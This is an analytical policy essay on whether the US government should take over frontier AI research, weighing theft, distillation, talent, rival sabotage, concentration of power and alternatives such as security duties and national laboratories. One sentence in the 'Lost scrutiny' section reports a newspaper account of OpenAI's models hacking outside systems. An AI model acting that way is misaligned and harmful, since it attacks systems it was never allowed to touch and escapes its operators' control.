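Nobody can yet test the claim that superintelligence would be decisive. The evidence from weaker models is mixed. Claude Mythos gave its few users an advantage in finding software flaws, but a lead of four to eight months over China has not visibly changed the military balance. Armies take years to reorganise around a new technology. The claim becomes more plausible if AI systems take over most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

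*An AI Manhattan project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, points out that armed forces also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing. Governments buy all of these, often without being the largest customer. This is a good reason to doubt that the state must own whatever its army needs. The comparison works less well for theft, because a spy who steals the plans for a power station still has to build one, while a stolen model can be used as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it.

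If a few months are decisive, the government also has to consider the months it would lose by reorganising the research. Aschenbrenner concedes that officials would probably act late and clumsily. He notes that Enrico Fermi first got only $6,000 from the government for his work on chain reactions, and that an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

### Who can keep the secret

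There is better evidence that companies cannot keep a determined state out. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale. That level is too low to stop a leading state's spies. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, but it fits what RAND found in 2024.

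That is an argument for helping companies, not necessarily for replacing them. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that experts interviewed by the *Financial Times* wanted closer cooperation with the government, which has classified intelligence about foreign hackers. Anthropic agreed that protecting the most powerful models was a joint job for government and industry.

The US government's poor record of protecting secrets makes a takeover look less attractive. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from Los Alamos. In 2015 the government revealed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Two years later hacking tools from the NSA appeared online, and North Korean hackers used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

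Merging the laboratories could still help, because a thief would have fewer places to try. Suppose a rival state has a 30 percent chance each year of stealing the best methods of each of four companies. If the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in a year is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. A single project with a 50 percent chance of being robbed would lower that risk, even though it was worse protected than each company. But a successful thief would then get all four companies' best methods at once.

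A state project would leave two other routes partly or wholly open. The first is distillation, which would continue as long as anyone sold access to the models. The government could end sales, but it would then have to replace the companies' revenue and probably most of their private investment, which far exceeds federal spending on AI. Aschenbrenner expected Congress to provide trillions of dollars.

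The second route is independent discovery. China has its own frontier developers, and no American programme can classify what they work out on their own. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, concluded in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that it was too late for governments to monopolise AI as they had once monopolised the bomb.

### What the country would give up

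#### People and speed

Security clearances normally go to citizens, and many of the best AI researchers in America are not citizens. A closed project could lose them, and some would take what they know to a foreign competitor. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that the real lessons of the Manhattan Project were the importance of talent and steady research funding, and that China is the country applying them.

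The Manhattan Project employed foreigners, including Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen and officially an enemy alien when he began working on it. A modern project could make similar exceptions, but they would carry a risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, who passed bomb secrets to the Soviet Union from Los Alamos, was a refugee from Germany. Exceptions for Chinese citizens would be the most valuable and the hardest to get past Congress.

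Secrecy also slows research when people can't find out what their colleagues have tried. The usual remedy is to let researchers talk freely within a secure site, as Robert Oppenheimer did at Los Alamos. That helped the bomb project finish in under three years, but it also gave Fuchs a great deal of information to pass to the Soviet Union.

A closed state project would widen the American lead only if it slowed Chinese research more than American research. As an invented example, suppose it slows American research by 20 percent and, by cutting off leaks and sales, slows Chinese research by 30 percent. The lead then grows each year by 1.2 months of normal progress. If Chinese research slows by only 10 percent, the lead shrinks by the same amount. Even in the first case, a three-month stoppage to get staff security clearances and move them would cancel two and a half years of gains. Anyone who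 proposes a state project needs some reason to think the first case more likely than the second.

#### Provoked rivals

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would try to stop the United States from building a decisive weapon. They expected a threatened state to spy on such a project, sabotage its training runs through cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, attack its data centres. China might also start a closed project of its own. They thought the fear of sabotage could deter any state from trying to dominate the others, and called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

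Advocates of a state project can reply that a private company close to building superintelligence would alarm Beijing just as much and be easier to sabotage. A government can also negotiate limits on its own project more easily than on companies it does not control. But a rival can learn a lot about an American company's models by using them, and a closed project would end that access. If Sarah Kreps is right that states assume the worst about what they can't see, moving the research into secrecy would itself make the race more dangerous.

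#### Concentrated power

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) examines how comparisons with nuclear weapons mislead AI policy. Such comparisons have become common in government, and energy secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons still finds the analogy useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to individuals, such as the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

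American nuclear weapons are an odd model for anyone worried about a few AI executives holding too much power, because, as Gibbons explains, the president alone can decide to launch them. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with it, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Moving AI into a state project could therefore replace those executives with a single, more powerful politician.

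Aschenbrenner saw part of this problem. He noted that even the vice president did not know about the bomb project during the war, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project. Confirmation would help, but senators who confirm an official may not know what the official is building.

The nuclear analogy also fails because anyone with access to a released AI model can do harm with it, whereas a bomb does harm when a government uses it. Gibbons cites two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of a powerful general-purpose tool. A chain of command determines who may launch a weapon, but it doesn't determine which hospitals, programmers or foreign customers should have a model that also helps hackers.

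#### Lost scrutiny

Wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' objections to the military use of their work, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams. AI companies are also secretive, but employees who talk to reporters usually risk only their jobs. In September 2026, for instance, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. In a classified programme, the sources for such a story could go to prison.

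Cleared members of Congress and inspectors could see more of a state project than they now see of an AI company. But there would be few of them, they would depend on what the project's staff showed them, and they could not publish a test for other scientists to repeat.

### Between a private company and a state laboratory

Most of these costs come from putting everything into one closed project. A government can choose something less drastic:

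| Arrangement | What it would stop | What it would leave untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties for companies | Some thefts by hackers and employees | Papers, legal job moves, distillation and foreign discoveries |
| Cleared staff and guarded sites, with companies in charge | More thefts, including some by state agencies | Distillation, if the models stay on sale, and foreign discoveries |
| Government stakes in companies | Nothing by themselves | Every route |
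| Contracts for classified use | Leaks of military questions, answers and specially adapted models | The company's original model and its research |
| National laboratories with company partners | The spread of results that the laboratories classify | Research inside the companies |
| Public research that stays open | Nothing | Every route, and it adds to what rivals can read |
| One closed state project | Publication, many job moves and, if sales end, distillation | Some theft, and foreign discoveries |

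Security duties would be the least burdensome option. They could require companies to limit who can copy model weights, watch for unusual traffic and let government experts test their systems by attacking them. ProtoThema notes that tighter access controls could slow development. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, which is a reason to impose the duties on all of them at once.

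Clearances could apply only to the people who handle weights and unpublished training methods, so foreign researchers could keep working on other things. But a company's researchers talk mostly about training methods, so the cleared group would tend to grow. The state could also supply the guarded buildings. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army build and secure sites while scientists do the research, as it did with the secret towns of the Second World War.

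Contracts for classified use protect the state's secrets better than the company's. When an intelligence agency runs a commercial model on its own network, a foreign spy can't easily see what the agency asks, but can still try to steal the same model's weights from the company's less secure data centre.

#### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal scientific data, AI models and the supercomputers of the national laboratories into a research platform. In December 2025 Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and 20 other organisations agreed to take part.

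The Energy Department's Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to science and leaves frontier AI research with companies, although the White House has compared it to the Manhattan Project. In June 2026 President Trump told the energy secretary to use it to develop national security applications too. The department's laboratories already know how to keep nuclear secrets and could classify those applications, but a new training method discovered at OpenAI would still belong to the company.

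Genesis would be a natural starting point if the US government ever wanted a state programme, because the laboratories have security-cleared staff and guarded sites. They would still need far more chips, as well as people who know how to train frontier models.

Openly published public research trains the researchers that companies and laboratories hire and lets outsiders check safety claims, although it would not slow a rival at all. A government could keep funding it while closing a small amount of work elsewhere, much as the Corson panel recommended in 1982.

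### Stakes and calls for nationalisation

In October, the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) that a weapon of mass destruction should not belong to oligarchs. After readers took this as a call for a bailout, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that he meant expropriation. He and Aschenbrenner both compare AI to weapons, but Ackerman objects to the companies' growing role in the security state, while Aschenbrenner would greatly expand that role.

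Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a milder measure in June. According to *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) adds that a public fund would hold the stock, share the profits with workers and give the public some say over the technology. Trump said he would look into a public stake, and officials reportedly held early talks with the companies.

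The idea had become less far-fetched. By December the US government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It owned about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, and Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies, contracts and security vetoes, and that the nationalisation of AI has already begun.

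Kalash's definition is too broad to be much use for questions of secrecy. A government with non-voting shares gets dividends but learns no more about the company's research than other shareholders do. It might also become less willing to restrict the company's sales, because it would lose money too. An analyst at Cato told CBS News that a referee should not have a personal stake in the teams. Partial state ownership may also put off foreign customers. Buntz quotes the AI critic Gary Marcus, who predicted that nobody abroad would trust a company partly owned by Washington, just as Washington distrusts China's Huawei.

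Industry leaders have talked about a full takeover mostly as a threat. In March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir warned that companies which destroyed jobs and refused to help the military would be nationalised. Sam Altman said a government AGI project might be better but did not look very likely (Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes the idea outright and notes that every major technological revolution has brought calls for political control.

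### What Washington has chosen so far

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It favours using outside AI over developing it in a state laboratory. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI from several suppliers, but lets them build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. A month earlier the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

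Other parts of the memorandum would make a closed programme easier to start. Officials had 90 days to plan high-security computing centres for future AI systems, and 120 days to set up partnerships with companies that wanted help against theft and distillation. That help could include intelligence about threats, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. Only "willing" companies take part, so a company that is careless about security can decline.

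Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, describes the government as a customer for technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, explains how the memorandum tries to compensate for this dependence through contracts. No company may switch off or substantially change a system the military relies on without the government's approval, and agencies should drop suppliers that repeatedly break the rules.

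Those terms are a response to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. A state laboratory would have ended that dispute by removing the company's right to object, which is either the main attraction of the idea or its main danger. Nguyen wants Congress to set the limits. Michael Horowitz, who argued in 2018 that commercial AI would spread quickly, asks how the United States gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

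Safety is still largely up to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord that he called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of directors to read the audit reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open whether these steps should later become law.

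On 3 December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and aim for a first committee meeting by the end of January (Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Under the published terms, the auditors report their findings to the board of directors, so the government would not automatically see them.

### What officials know about private research

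In the 1970s GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret. In 2026 companies found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and the US government had to learn of them from those companies. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that private disclosures by AI companies led to the NSA's public warning of 2 December.

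The companies had been talking to officials since the summer. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google reported unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did.

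Three days after the warning, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. They said that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) interprets their statement as a sign that they are continuing the research, because they argue in it that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries".

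The companies have an interest in that conclusion, but their experience supports it. Two competitors found such weaknesses within months of each other, so a Chinese laboratory with a somewhat weaker model might soon do the same. A closed state programme could have hidden the American discoveries, but it could not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from finding similar weaknesses itself.

A state laboratory would have told officials about the weaknesses sooner. It might also have told the public later, or never, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and could have used the weaknesses for spying. In this case the NSA urged everyone to upgrade, which was an easier choice because at least two companies already knew about the weaknesses and the agency could not count on keeping them secret.

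VandeHei reports that the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and broadly approves of it. The arrangement is hard to judge because outsiders can't tell which models officials stopped, or why. It also depends on companies submitting their models.

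A legal duty to report certain discoveries would close part of that gap without moving anyone into a state laboratory. It could cover discoveries such as new attacks on widely used encryption and training methods that sharply reduce the compute a dangerous model needs. Officials would need enough experts to understand the reports and enough security to protect them, because a central file of such discoveries would be an attractive target. They would also depend on the company to recognise what it had found, and OpenAI may not have recognised the importance of one result in its matrix multiplication paper.
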